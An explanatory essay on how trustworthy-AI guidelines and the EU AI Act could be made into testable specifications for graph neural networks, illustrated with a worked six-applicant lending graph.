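# Trustworthy AI guidelines as a basis for specifying trustworthiness in graph learning

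## Graphs, graph neural networks and what a specification is

Trustworthy AI guidelines are documents in which governments and expert bodies say how people should build and use artificial intelligence. They usually have no legal force, and their recommendations are general: systems should be robust, keep personal data private and treat people fairly, and someone should be accountable for the results.

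Graph learning is machine learning on data where both the records and the connections between them matter. Payment networks, social networks and molecules all have this form. Its most popular models are graph neural networks (GNNs), but *Graph Learning* (Xia, Peng and colleagues, 2025) also includes methods based on random walks and matrix factorisation in the field.

The connections in a graph make the guidelines hard to apply. Researchers developed most technical methods for trustworthy AI on independent records, such as separate photographs. These methods generally do not transfer to graphs, according to *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthy Graph Neural Networks* (Dai, Zhao and colleagues, 2022).

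### Six loan applicants

A graph is a set of nodes and a set of edges, where each edge joins two nodes. Nodes joined by an edge are neighbours. A feature is a piece of information about a node, usually a number, such as a person's income or an atom's charge. Edges can also have directions, strengths or types, but the example does not use these.

Six people, A to F, apply to the same lender. Each has one feature, a credit score between 0 and 1. An edge joins two applicants if the lender has a record linking them, such as regular payments between them. The edges are A–B, A–C, B–C, C–D, D–E, D–F and E–F, which form two triangles joined by C–D. A, B and C belong to one demographic group and D, E and F to the other. The lender's model averages each person's score with their neighbours' scores and approves anyone whose average is 0.5 or more.

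| Applicant | Own score | Neighbours | Calculation | Output | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | B, C | (0.9 + 0.8 + 0.4) / 3 | 0.70 | approve |
| B | 0.8 | A, C | (0.8 + 0.9 + 0.4) / 3 | 0.70 | approve |
| C | 0.4 | A, B, D | (0.4 + 0.9 + 0.8 + 0.6) / 4 | 0.675 | approve |
| D | 0.6 | C, E, F | (0.6 + 0.4 + 0.3 + 0.2) / 4 | 0.375 | refuse |
| E | 0.3 | D, F | (0.3 + 0.6 + 0.2) / 3 | 0.367 | refuse |
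| F | 0.2 | D, E | (0.2 + 0.6 + 0.3) / 3 | 0.367 | refuse |

The model approves C because it has two strong neighbours and refuses D because it has three weak ones. From their own scores alone, it would approve D and refuse C.

The lender could argue that the neighbours' scores carry real information about D if people who pay each other also tend to have similar repayment records. This tendency of connected nodes to resemble one another is called homophily, and much of graph learning depends on it. Homophily doesn't settle whether D should accept the lender's argument, though, and the lender now approves everyone in one group and no one in the other.

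### Message passing

The lender's averaging is a bare version of message passing, the step that nearly all GNNs repeat. Every node has a representation, a list of numbers that starts out as the node's features. One round then goes as follows:

1. For each node, the network collects the current representations of the neighbours.
2. It merges them into one summary, using an operation such as a sum, a mean or a maximum. The order of the inputs must not affect the result, because neighbours have no natural order.
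3. It combines the summary with the node's own representation, and the result is the node's new representation.

All nodes update at the same time, from the old values. In the notation that Dai and colleagues use, the representation *h* of node *v* after round *k* is

$$h_v^{(k)} = \text{COMBINE}^{(k)}\Big(h_v^{(k-1)},\ \text{AGGREGATE}^{(k-1)}\big(\{h_u^{(k-1)} : u \in N(v)\}\big)\Big)$$

where *N(v)* is the set of neighbours of *v*. The general scheme comes from Gilmer, Schoenholz and colleagues (2017), in *Neural Message Passing for Quantum Chemistry*, who noticed that at least eight existing models differed only in what they plugged into these slots.

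One of the eight is the graph convolutional network (GCN), which Kipf and Welling (2016), in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*, introduced. Written for a single node, its layer is

$$h_v^{(k)} = \sigma\Big(\sum_{u \in N(v) \cup \{v\}} \frac{1}{\sqrt{d_u d_v}}\, W^{(k)} h_u^{(k-1)}\Big)$$

Here *d* is a node's number of neighbours plus one for the node itself. *W* is a matrix of weights that the network learns from examples and applies to every node, and σ is a simple non-linear function, often one that replaces negative numbers with zero. The square root adjusts for how many connections each node has, so a neighbour with few connections counts for more than one with many.

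In the lending graph, A and B have *d* = 3, and C and D have *d* = 4. With *W* set to 1, the layer's output for C is 0.4/4 + 0.6/4 + (0.9 + 0.8)/√12, or about 0.741, and its output for D is about 0.394. The lender would approve the same three people.

The lending model replaces the square-root weights with a plain mean over the node and its neighbours. *Inductive Representation Learning on Large Graphs* (Hamilton, Ying and Leskovec, 2017) presents this mean as a variant of the GCN that differs from the original only by a minor normalising constant. *Meta-learning optimizes predictions of missing links in real-world networks* (2025) still uses it, but over every neighbour, without the sampling that the 2017 paper used to keep large graphs manageable. A working GNN would also learn *W* from past loans, but the lending model learns nothing so that the arithmetic is easy to follow.

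Each extra round extends the reach by one edge. After one round, A's output depends on A, B and C. A second round of averaging, applied to the outputs in the table, gives A 0.692. This value includes one-twelfth of D's score, which reaches A through C even though A and D share no edge. In a network with *L* layers, a node's output depends on everything within *L* steps of it. In practice *L* is small, and Kipf and Welling got their best results with two or three layers.

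Using the edges can make predictions much more accurate. Kipf and Welling tested their network on Cora, a collection of 2,708 scientific papers with citations as edges. The task was to sort the papers into seven topics after training on 20 labelled papers per topic. The GCN got 81.5% right, compared with 55.1% for a version of the network without the edges. On Pubmed, a larger citation network, the gap was much smaller, 79.0% against 71.4%.

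Averaging over neighbours suits citation networks, since papers mostly cite papers on the same topic. Bahi (2026), in *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains*, gives fraud as the opposite case. Fraudulent accounts deliberately connect to honest ones, so averaging obscures the signal the model needs, and a carelessly designed graph model can do worse than one that ignores the edges.

### What these models predict

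In node classification, the model assigns a label to each node, as the lender does. Banks and payment companies can use it to find fraud in transaction networks. In link prediction, the model estimates whether an edge between two nodes exists or should exist, as in friend recommendation on social media.

Graph classification predicts one label for a whole graph, and graph regression predicts one number. Chemistry is the usual example. Gilmer and colleagues trained networks to predict 13 properties of small organic molecules, with atoms as nodes and bonds as edges, on a dataset of about 134,000 molecules. After the last round of message passing, a function pools all the atoms' representations into a single prediction. The conventional quantum-mechanical calculation took about an hour for one of the larger molecules in the set. The network ran roughly 300,000 times faster and matched the calculation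 to within the chemists' standard of accuracy on 11 of the 13 properties.

In node classification, the meaning of a test result also depends on whether the setting is transductive or inductive. In the transductive setting, the test nodes are already in the graph during training and only their labels are missing. Kipf and Welling's Cora result is transductive because the network had the text and citations of all the test papers during training. In the inductive setting, the test nodes are new. Hamilton, Ying and Leskovec built their method for this setting and tested it on unseen Reddit posts and on whole protein networks that were not used in training.

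A lender needs the inductive kind, because new applicants keep arriving. Bahi warns that a model can do well on nodes that were present during training and then fail on new ones, if it has in effect memorised positions in the graph. A new applicant can also change the results of existing ones. Suppose G applies with a score of 0.5 and has one edge, which connects it to C. G's output is 0.45, so G is refused, and C's output drops from 0.675 to 0.64 although nothing about C has changed.

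### Why connected records are not independent

Most machine-learning theory assumes that examples are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.). Independent means that one example carries no information about another, and identically distributed means that they all come from the same source. Photographs drawn at random from a large collection come close to meeting this assumption. If it holds, the error rate on a test set is a fair estimate of the error rate on future cases, and the uncertainty in that estimate shrinks predictably as the test set grows.

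A graph violates the independence assumption in two ways. The data are already dependent because of homophily, so if D defaults, that is some evidence about E and F. The model then adds more dependence. Even if the six credit scores were independent draws, the outputs for A and B would be identical because each is the average of the same three numbers. A lender who tests the model on both A and B has therefore run only one test.

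Correlated errors can make an estimated error rate much less precise. Suppose a model is tested on 100 applicants, and its errors on any two of them have a correlation of only 0.1. The estimate is then about as precise as one from 100 / (1 + 99 × 0.1), or roughly nine, independent applicants. The loss of precision is usually smaller in real graphs, since dependence tends to fade with distance, but there is still some loss.

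Theorists have been slow to deal with this. In *Understanding Generalization in Node and Link Prediction*, Vasileiou, Stoll and Morris (2025) say that existing work on these tasks often relies on unrealistic i.i.d. assumptions, and they derive guarantees that allow for dependence. *Generalization bounds for learning under graph-dependence* (2022), a survey, describes an older method, which sorts dependent items into sets whose members are independent of each other and then reasons about each set. In the lending graph, still supposing independent scores, A's output shares no score with E's, and B's shares none with F's, but C's and D's each share scores with everyone else's. The six people therefore form four sets, {A, E}, {B, F}, {C} and {D}, which are a weak basis for a guarantee.

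*Enhancing Node-Level Graph Domain Adaptation by Alleviating Local Dependency* (2025) gets a similar result by treating the node features as draws along a random walk. The guarantee is tighter when the walk's position becomes independent of its starting point more quickly. The paper also argues that message passing can create the dependence that loosens the guarantee.

This applies less to predictions about whole graphs. Molecules in a dataset have no edges between them, so graph classification is close to ordinary supervised learning, with each graph as an independent example, as William Hamilton's textbook chapter *Introduction* points out. The difficulty arises in predictions about nodes and edges inside a single connected graph, which is where people usually appear in the data.

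### From a principle to a specification

A principle is a general value, such as fairness, and is too general to test a model against directly. A requirement is a duty, derived from a principle, that a particular system can meet or fail to meet. A metric is a number used as evidence of whether the system meets the requirement. A specification is a written set of requirements precise enough to check, with the conditions, thresholds and evidence for each.

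Drinking-water rules show the whole process. The principle, as EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2017)753* (2020) reproduces it from the EU's drinking-water directive, is that water should be "wholesome and clean". The requirement is that it contain nothing in concentrations that could endanger health. One metric is micrograms of lead per litre. The specification adds a limit, which legalblog.ie's *Drinking Water [EU]* gives as 5 micrograms, and rules for taking the sample: one litre, at a random time of day, from the consumer's own tap, without running the water first. The last rule matters because lead seeps into water that stands in old pipes. An inspector who ran the tap for a minute would get a lower reading, but the household would be no safer.

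People can take each step in more than one way. Van de Poel's *Design for values* (2024) shows this with a health app, where three meanings of privacy lead to three different sets of requirements. If privacy means secrecy, the app should collect as little data as possible and delete it after a while. If it means control, the app needs a way for users to choose who gets what, and to change their minds. If it means that information should stay in the setting where people shared it, so that a doctor may have it but an employer may not, the designers must establish the norms of that setting and build them in. People can also choose the wrong metric. *From Vague Social / Ethical Values to Concrete Design Requirements* (2018), the Delft Design for Values Institute's summary of a lecture by Van de Poel, includes a participant's remark that what is easy to measure is not necessarily what is valuable.

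Abeywickrama, Bennaceur and colleagues (2022) observe in *On Specifying for Trustworthiness* that every technique for demonstrating that a system is trustworthy, from mathematical proof to testing to monitoring in use, needs a specification to start from. Their example of a rule that isn't a specification is the UK Highway Code's instruction that a driver who has overtaken should return to the left promptly without cutting in. Learner drivers pick up what this means from practice and correction, but an automated car needs a more explicit rule.

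The lending graph shows how using edges can make a fairness requirement harder to meet. Suppose the lender decides that fairness requires, among other things, that no refused applicant has a higher score than an approved one. The metric is the number of pairs that break this rule, and the threshold is zero. A model that takes applicants one at a time and applies a single cut-off to their scores passes whatever the data. The lending model has nine pairs of an approved and a refused applicant, and it fails because one pair, C and D, breaks the rule.

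But "score" has become ambiguous. If it means the model's output instead of the applicant's own score, the count is zero and the same model passes. Whether the model passes also depends on the edges. If D–E and D–F are deleted, D's output rises to exactly 0.5, so the lender approves D and the violation disappears, even though nobody's credit score has changed. The specification must therefore state which edges count and on what date, which a lender scoring applicants one at a time would not need to do.

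## How the main guidelines define robustness, privacy, accountability and fairness

A lender that needs a specification can draw its principles from the many lists that governments and expert bodies have published. Six well-known lists come from an EU expert group, a US standards agency, the OECD, UNESCO, a Chinese expert committee and the Université de Montréal. All six include privacy, fairness, accountability and something close to robustness, but they differ in what each term covers, so a system that satisfies one list can fall short of another.

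### The EU guidelines

The European Commission set up its independent High-Level Expert Group on AI in June 2018, with 52 members from 28 countries. The group published a draft that December, received more than 500 comments on it and presented the final text on 8 April 2019. Smuha (2019), the group's coordinator, writes in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* that the members wanted more than another list of principles. Organisations could endorse a voluntary list for the publicity and then not act on it.

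According to the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), trustworthy AI is lawful, ethical, and robust both technically and socially. Robustness is a separate component from ethics because people with good intentions can still build a system that accidentally does harm.

The ethical component rests on four principles, which the group drew from human rights law: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability. Explicability means, roughly, that people can find out what a system does and why. From the principles the group derived seven requirements, and Smuha lists the parts of each:

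1. Human agency and oversight, which includes fundamental rights.
2. Technical robustness and safety: security and resistance to attack, a fallback plan, general safety, accuracy, reliability and reproducibility.
3. Privacy and data governance: respect for privacy, the quality and integrity of the data, and control of who has access to it.
4. Transparency: traceability, explainability and communication.
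5. Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness: avoiding unfair bias, making systems accessible, and involving the people they affect.
6. Societal and environmental well-being: sustainability, social impact and effects on democracy.
7. Accountability: auditability, reducing and reporting negative impacts, trade-offs and redress.

These "requirements" are still too general to determine whether a particular system meets them. For example, a system should be "resilient and secure", but that phrase doesn't specify how resilient the lender's system must be. The group added a list of assessment questions to make the requirements more specific.

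The headings a company follows when it reports on its AI "requirement by requirement" could easily have been different, because the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI rearranged them late in the drafting. The group's *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018) had two components, five principles and ten requirements. The fifth principle was beneficence, the duty to do good. The draft listed robustness separately from safety, and privacy separately from data governance. Four months later the group had merged the ten requirements into six and added societal and environmental well-being as a seventh.

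### Five other texts

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) also lists seven items, though not the same ones, in *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of its AI Risk Management Framework, which the agency is now revising. NIST's seven are validity with reliability, safety, security with resilience, accountability with transparency, explainability with interpretability, privacy, and fairness, which includes managing harmful bias. NIST's diagram places "valid and reliable" beneath the other characteristics because a system that does not do its job cannot be trustworthy. It places "accountable and transparent" along the side because it bears on all the others. Several of the definitions are quoted from international technical standards and are more exact than those in the other texts.

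In May 2019, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of 38 mostly rich countries, adopted the first intergovernmental standard on AI, the *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019). It has five principles, and the member governments revised it in 2023 and 2024. By the time the OECD published *Evolving with innovation* (2024), 47 jurisdictions, including the EU, had endorsed the Recommendation. It does not legally bind them, but the OECD expects them to do their best to carry it out.

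UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) sets out four values and ten principles, followed by a long series of policies for governments. All 193 member states of the United Nations' education, science and culture agency adopted the text by acclamation in November 2021, and the agency published it the next year.

China's National New Generation Artificial Intelligence Governance Expert Committee issued eight short principles in June 2019. DigiChina's *Chinese Expert Group Offers 'Governance Principles' for 'Responsible AI'* (2019) contains an English translation.

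The Montréal Declaration (2018) is the only one of the six that began with members of the public. The Université de Montréal and Quebec's research funding agency launched it after more than a year of consultation with citizens, experts and officials, according to Mila's *Official Launch of the Montréal Declaration for Responsible Development of Artificial Intelligence* (2018). The organisers started with seven values and ended with ten principles, adding solidarity, inclusion, caution and environmental responsibility during the process.

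The table gives the wording closest to a definition in each text.

| Text | Robustness | Privacy | Fairness | Accountability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission | "resilient and secure", with a "fall back plan" | "full respect for privacy and data protection", plus data governance | "Unfair bias must be avoided" | "mechanisms" for "responsibility and accountability", with auditability and redress |
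| NIST | "maintain its level of performance under a variety of circumstances" | "norms and practices that help to safeguard human autonomy, identity, and dignity" | "concerns for equality and equity" | "Accountability presupposes transparency" |
| OECD | works in "normal use, foreseeable use or misuse, or other adverse conditions" | named among the values to respect, without a definition | "non-discrimination and equality", "social justice" | "accountable for the proper functioning of AI systems" |
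| UNESCO | no such heading; avoid "vulnerabilities to attack" | "a right essential to the protection of human dignity" | "safeguard fairness and non-discrimination of any kind" | responsibility "ultimately" lies with "AI actors" |
| DigiChina (Chinese principles) | "improve the robustness and tamper-resistance of AI" | "right to know and right to choose" | "promote equality of opportunity" | "clarify the responsibilities of developers, users, beneficiaries" |
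| Montréal Declaration | "strict reliability, security, and integrity requirements" | "extensive control over their personal data" | must not "create, reinforce, or reproduce discrimination" | "Only human beings can be held responsible" |

### Robustness

The EU group put several properties under technical robustness. It said a system should resist attacks, such as someone planting false records in the training data, and keep behaving as intended when its surroundings change. The group wanted a fallback for when something goes wrong, such as switching to fixed rules or handing over to a person. It also included reproducibility, which means that a system behaves the same way when somebody repeats a test under the same conditions.

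Each of these would give the lender a different task. If the payment records fail to arrive one morning, the lender could fall back on each applicant's own credit score, but it would then approve D and refuse C, the reverse of its normal decisions. To make its results reproducible, the lender must keep a copy of the edges as they stood at the time of each decision, because the output can't be reproduced from the credit scores alone.

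NIST instead treats robustness as another name for generalizability, the ability to perform well in new circumstances, and puts it under "valid and reliable". It puts deliberate attacks under "secure and resilient", including data poisoning and adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to cause the model to make a mistake. NIST acknowledges that resilience and robustness are related, but an organisation that follows its headings will collect the evidence for each separately.

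The division makes sense for the lending graph, where D gets a loan if the edges D–E and D–F both disappear. Suppose two of the seven edges are lost by accident, at random. Only one of the 21 possible pairs gets D approved, so the lender could reasonably call D's refusal robust. But if D knows how the model works and can hide payments from the lender, D will pick exactly this pair. The same change in the data has a 1 in 21 chance in the first case and is close to certain in the second. A specification that requires only "robustness to missing edges" leaves unclear which case the lender has to test.

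The OECD comes closest to the EU of the other four bodies. It asks for robustness, security and safety throughout a system's life, and for a way to override, repair or shut down a system that behaves in unwanted ways. But it rules out only "unreasonable" risks, so someone still has to decide which risks are reasonable.

The Montréal Declaration focuses on the period before launch, requiring systems to pass tests that hurt no one and are open to public authorities. Testing before launch would not be enough for the lender, whose graph keeps changing afterwards, as it did when G applied.

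UNESCO has a principle of "safety and security", which covers unwanted harm and weakness to attack, but no separate principle for robustness. Chinese has one word, *anquan*, for both safety and security, so the DigiChina translation uses "secure/safe". The Chinese committee also put robustness in the same principle as transparency, explainability and human control. Only two of the six texts, the EU's and the OECD's, have a heading for robustness.

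The guidelines also disagree about accuracy. The EU group made it part of robustness, while NIST lists it alongside robustness and warns that the two can be in tension. A lender that combined them into a single score could not report on that tension.

### Privacy

The EU guidelines combine privacy with data governance, so the requirement covers more than secrecy. The lender also has to maintain the quality of its payment records and decide which employees may see them. A wrong record fails this requirement even if nobody outside the lender ever learns of it.

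The EU group applies privacy protection to information that a system produces about people, as well as information they provide. It warns that records of ordinary behaviour can reveal someone's age, religion, politics or sexual orientation. NIST also warns that AI systems can infer people's identities or previously private facts about them.

In the lending graph, A can infer C's credit score from a few numbers even if the lender keeps its database secure. Suppose the lender tells A that her output, 0.70, is the average of three scores. A knows that her own score is 0.9, and B has told her that his is 0.8. The third score, C's, must then be 3 × 0.70 − 0.9 − 0.8 = 0.4.

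The six bodies put different ideas at the centre of privacy. Van de Poel's health app example, in the previous section, separated privacy as secrecy from privacy as control, and the guidelines use both meanings. NIST names anonymity, confidentiality and control as values that should guide design, and recommends techniques such as removing names and publishing only totals. The Montréal Declaration goes furthest towards control, saying that people should not have to give up control of their data to use a service and should always be able to disconnect. It also protects "the intimacy of thoughts and emotions", which has no obvious counterpart in a loan model but would matter for a model that read people's messages.

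UNESCO treats privacy as a human right. It asks for a lawful basis for using personal data and for an assessment of the effects on privacy, including social effects. The OECD hardly defines privacy in its AI text, since it already has standards on privacy and data protection. It groups privacy with fairness, the rule of law and labour rights in one principle.

Control over data is awkward to apply to an edge, because an edge describes two people. The Chinese committee wanted people to be able to withdraw permission to use their data. If C withdraws permission for the lender to use the payments between A and C, the lender must delete that edge, and A's output rises from 0.70 to 0.85. If C had a strong score instead, deleting the edge would lower A's output. The Chinese principle gives A a right to choose too, but it has no rule for cases where A and C choose differently.

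### Fairness

The EU group defined fairness as both substantive and procedural. Substantive fairness means that benefits and costs are justly distributed and that people are free from unfair bias, discrimination and stigma. Procedural fairness means that people can contest a decision and obtain redress, which requires them to know who is answerable for it and how it was made.

The lending model has both a fairness problem and an accountability problem. It approves all three applicants in one group and none in the other, and D, who has a better score than C, has nobody to complain to. Opening an appeals office would deal with the lack of accountability but might leave the approvals unchanged. The lender could also even out the approvals and still refuse to hear complaints.

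The EU group separated the two sides of fairness when it turned its principles into requirements. Unfair bias stayed under "diversity, non-discrimination and fairness", which also covers accessibility and the involvement of affected people, while redress moved to accountability. UNESCO asks for an "effective remedy" against discrimination as part of fairness. The OECD wants people to have the information they need to challenge an output, and puts this under transparency. A lender that checked only the passages headed "fairness" would find a right to a remedy in UNESCO's text but miss the equivalents in the other two texts.

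The guidelines differ in how strict their substantive fairness standards are. UNESCO asks for "all reasonable efforts" to minimise discriminatory results, so the lender could comply by documenting what it tried. The Chinese committee wrote of eliminating bias at every stage from data collection to application. Under the Montréal Declaration, a system must not reproduce existing discrimination, and AI development should reduce social inequality.

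Whether the lending model meets these standards depends heavily on how the word "reproduce" is read. The model uses payments and never an applicant's group, but people in this example mostly have payment links within their own group. If the second group has low scores because of past discrimination, averaging over neighbours passes the effect on to D, even though D's own score is good enough. That looks like a breach of the Montréal text. The lender has a somewhat better defence under the Chinese principle of "equality of opportunity", because it applies the same formula to everybody.

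NIST is the most hesitant about defining fairness. It notes that ideas of fairness differ between cultures and may shift with the application, and that balanced predictions across groups do not make a system fair if, for example, disabled people cannot use it. Instead of a definition, it lists three sources of bias: systemic bias in institutions and society, statistical bias from unrepresentative samples, and the mental habits of the people who build and use the system. All three can occur without any intent to discriminate. Auditors can use this list to look for bias, but it gives no criterion for when to stop looking.

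### Accountability

The EU group divides accountability into four parts. Auditability means that internal or external assessors can examine the algorithms, the data and the design process. Reporting means that people can raise negative effects and get a response, with protection for whistle-blowers. Under the third part, when two requirements conflict, the organisation should record which one it favoured and why. The fourth part is redress for people whom the system has treated unjustly.

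Most of the accountability requirements concern the organisation using the model. Calculations on the lending model's outputs cannot show whether the lender has an appeals office or protects employees who report faults. Checking this means examining the lender's documents, staff and procedures, whereas a test on data can provide at least some of the evidence for robustness.

Traceability is the part of accountability with the clearest technical content. The OECD asks for records of the datasets, processes and decisions in a system's life, so that people can analyse its outputs and answer questions about them. In the 2019 version, traceability and risk management were part of the principle on robustness, security and safety. The OECD moved both to the accountability principle in 2024, judging it more suitable. For the lender, traceability would include storing the graph's edges as they were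 on the day of each decision. If C asks after G's arrival why her output was 0.675, the lender can't explain it from the current graph alone, which gives 0.64.

The bodies also disagree about who can be accountable. Under the Montréal Declaration, only human beings can be held accountable. UNESCO allows responsibility to rest with people or with "existing legal entities", which would include the lender as a company. The Chinese committee spreads responsibility over developers, users and beneficiaries, and the OECD lets it vary with each party's role.

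The guidelines conflict most sharply over harm from a system that worked properly. The Montréal text holds that it is "not reasonable to place blame" on the people who developed or used a system if it is proven to be reliable and was used as intended. UNESCO holds that responsibility and liability should always rest with somebody. The two positions are compatible if the lender can be responsible without being to blame, so that it owes D a correction even though none of its employees did anything wrong. But the Montréal text does not distinguish blame from responsibility, and a lender could read it as permission to do nothing.

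### Explicability

Procedural fairness and accountability both depend on explanation, since D can hardly contest a decision without knowing its grounds. The EU group called this principle explicability and the matching requirement transparency. The principle calls for open processes, honest communication about what a system can do and what it is for, and decisions that the people affected can understand as far as possible. The group included "as far as possible" because some models are too complex to explain, and for those it accepted substitutes such as traceability and audits.

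NIST separates three terms that other authors often mix up. Transparency concerns what happened in a system, explainability how it reached a decision, and interpretability why it reached that decision, in terms that mean something to the user. In D's case, transparency means disclosing that the model gave 0.375 and the lender refused the loan. Explainability means showing that the model averaged D's 0.6 with 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2, the scores of the people D pays. For interpretability, the lender has to say why those people's scores should count at all.

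The Montréal Declaration says the lender should name the most important factors in plain language and give the same form of justification "we would demand of a human". By this standard, if a model rejects D because of D's acquaintances, its owner has as much to justify as a loan officer who did the same. The OECD is less strict, asking for plain information on the factors behind a decision only "where feasible and useful". UNESCO asks for more than this. Its idea of explainability includes how each part of an algorithm contributes to the result, and it says people should be able to put their case to a staff member with the power to correct the decision.

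### Counting the agreement

Six texts are a small sample of a large literature. The best-known survey is by Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, who found 84 documents with principles or guidelines for AI, 88% of them from after 2016. The *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)* describes how they chose them. Each had to come from an institution, refer to AI or a related idea in its title or description, express a moral preference for some course of action, and be in English, German, French, Italian or Greek. The researchers then labelled the contents by hand and grouped the labels into eleven principles. Five of these appear in more than half the documents:

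| Principle | Documents, out of 84 | Some of the labels in the group |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 73 | explainability, interpretability, disclosure |
| Justice and fairness | 68 | equality, non-discrimination, remedy, redress |
| Non-maleficence (avoiding harm) | 60 | safety, security, prevention |
| Responsibility | 60 | accountability, liability |
| Privacy | 47 | personal or private information |

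No principle appears in all 84 documents. The survey has no label for robustness, so it does not show how many documents include it, although safety and security partly overlap with it. The survey counts redress under fairness, while the EU guidelines put it under accountability, and different groupings would have changed the totals.

The 84 documents also do not represent 84 independent opinions. Three come from the AI Now Institute, a US research group, and two successive versions of one engineering association's guidance are counted separately. The United States and the United Kingdom produced 34 of the documents. No country in Africa or South America is represented except through international bodies, and China does not appear at all.

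Fjeld, Achten and colleagues, in *Principled Artificial Intelligence* (2020), compared 36 prominent documents. They found 47 principles and sorted them into eight themes, which they call a "normative core". Four of the themes are privacy, accountability, fairness, and safety and security. The other four are transparency, human control, professional responsibility and the promotion of human values.

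Thilo Hagendorff's *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2020) covers 22 guidelines. *A Framework for Ethical AI at the United Nations* (2021) cites it as showing that accountability, privacy and fairness each appear in about 80% of the guidelines, and that no principle appears in all of them. Jobin and colleagues found almost the same figure for fairness (81%) but a much lower one for privacy (56%). The two surveys were published only a year apart, so the difference in privacy probably reflects which documents the researchers chose and how they labelled them more than a change in what guideline writers think.

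The principles a document mentions also vary with the type of institution that wrote it. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute's overview of such surveys describes one in which companies mentioned privacy and security much less than other institutions did, and governments mentioned accountability much less. These principles could be inconvenient for the institutions that mentioned them less, although the survey cannot show that this is the reason.

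### Whether shared words mean shared principles

Counts like these may make agreement look deeper than it is, as Jobin and colleagues point out about their own results. They found that authors who used the same word differed on what it meant, why it mattered, whom it applied to and how to put it into practice. For transparency, the most common principle, some authors wanted organisations to disclose source code, and others wanted them to disclose a system's limits, the laws that govern it or the money invested in it. Data protection offices and non-profit organisations tended to propose audits, while companies mostly suggested technical solutions.

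People also disagreed openly while the EU text was being drafted. Smuha recalls that the public comments on the draft contradicted each other, most obviously on whether to discuss artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical AI with broad human-level abilities. Some readers found the draft too negative about AI and others found it too optimistic. The experts were split on the same points. General wording helps people with such different views finish a document together, but it also hides their remaining disagreements.

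Defenders of the guidelines can reply that principles are supposed to be general. The introduction to the Montréal Declaration allows different interpretations of its principles, but not "just any" interpretation, and requires readers to interpret each principle consistently with the others. The EU group's layers similarly let people agree on a principle first and argue later about the requirements and assessment questions, when they have a particular system to assess. NIST likewise leaves the choice of metrics and thresholds to human judgement. On this view, the differences that Jobin and colleagues found remain to be resolved and do not prove that the agreement was empty.

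The reply is convincing for plain violations. A lender that refused everyone in one group because of their group would violate fairness in all six texts, and one that published its applicants' credit scores would violate privacy. The reply helps much less with the lending model, which does not use group membership but still approves only one group. The lender can point out that one formula applies to everybody, D can point to the result, and both can call their position non-discrimination. Settling the dispute requires choosing a metric and a threshold, and the guidelines don't specify either.

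## From voluntary guidelines to checklists, standards and law

Official bodies have tried to make the guidelines more concrete. The EU's expert group wrote a checklist, the EU passed a law, and standards organisations are now writing the technical detail for it. In the United States, NIST has published a catalogue of attacks. Most of these texts list what the lender should examine and document, but very few set a numerical threshold for its model.

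### The EU's self-assessment list

The expert group attached a first list of questions to its 2019 guidelines and then piloted it. According to the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence's *The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, organisations could comment from June 2019 through an online survey, in-depth interviews or the AI Alliance, the Commission's discussion forum. More than 350 stakeholders took part. The group presented the final list, known as ALTAI, on 17 July 2020, according to the European Commission's *Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI)*.

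The group shortened the list after the pilot, removed overlapping questions and let users skip ones that earlier answers had made irrelevant. It also separated legal obligations from recommendations and used fewer ambiguous adjectives.

ALTAI's robustness section asks whether the organisation considered attacks such as data poisoning and model evasion, in which someone alters an input to get a different output. Its privacy section asks about measures such as a data protection impact assessment, and its accountability section asks whether independent third parties can audit the system. The lender can answer all of these yes or no. Few questions call for a number, though one asks how long the organisation will provide security updates. A fairness question asks about metrics for testing the organisation's chosen definition of fairness, but the organisation chooses the metric and pass mark.

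The lender could truthfully answer yes to the question about evasion after a single meeting, even though D could still get a loan by hiding the payments to E and F. Organisations can also pick the questions that suit their system and add their own, and no outsider has to check the answers. This makes sense for a tool meant to start discussions inside a company, but it makes a completed list weak evidence about how a model behaves.

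### The AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 turned many of the same requirements into law. Its most detailed duties apply to "high-risk" systems. These are either stand-alone systems for sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and credit assessment, or parts of regulated products such as machinery. Most of the duties fall on the provider, the company that develops the system, and some on the deployer, the organisation that uses it. A lender that builds and uses its own model is both. Companies that breach these duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

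| Article | Principle | Main duty | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, data governance | Fairness, data quality | Use relevant, "sufficiently representative" data and look for bias | How representative, and which measure of bias |
| 12, record-keeping | Accountability | Build the system to log events automatically | Which inputs to log |
| 13, transparency | Explicability | Let deployers interpret the output, and tell them how accurate it is | How much explanation is enough |
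| 14, human oversight | Human autonomy | Let a person override or stop the system | How often a person should step in |
| 15, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Prevention of harm | Achieve an "appropriate level" of each | The level |

"Appropriate" is just the kind of adjective that the expert group had tried to remove from its checklist.

Other articles fill some of the gaps. Article 17 requires a quality management system that sets out who is responsible for what. Article 27 requires even private lenders to assess the effects on people's fundamental rights before using a credit-scoring system. Article 86 gives people like D a right to an explanation of the system's role in a decision and the main elements of that decision. The Act leaves most privacy matters to existing data protection law.

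The Act does set a few exact numbers. For example, companies must keep a high-risk system's logs for at least six months, and two people must normally confirm a match from a system that identifies people remotely by their faces. Article 12 also lists what the logs of these face-identification systems must include, such as the database used to check a face. The Act has no such list for credit systems, so the lender's logs could leave out the edges needed to reproduce D's refusal.

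Neither ALTAI nor the AI Act mentions graph data, and some of the Act's terms become ambiguous when applied to it. Suppose the lender tests its model on A, C, D and F. This sample looks representative by group and average score, with two people from each group and an average of 0.525, compared with 0.533 for all six applicants. However, one in three of its edges joins people from different groups, compared with one in seven in the full graph. Article 10 does not settle whether the edges have to be representative too.

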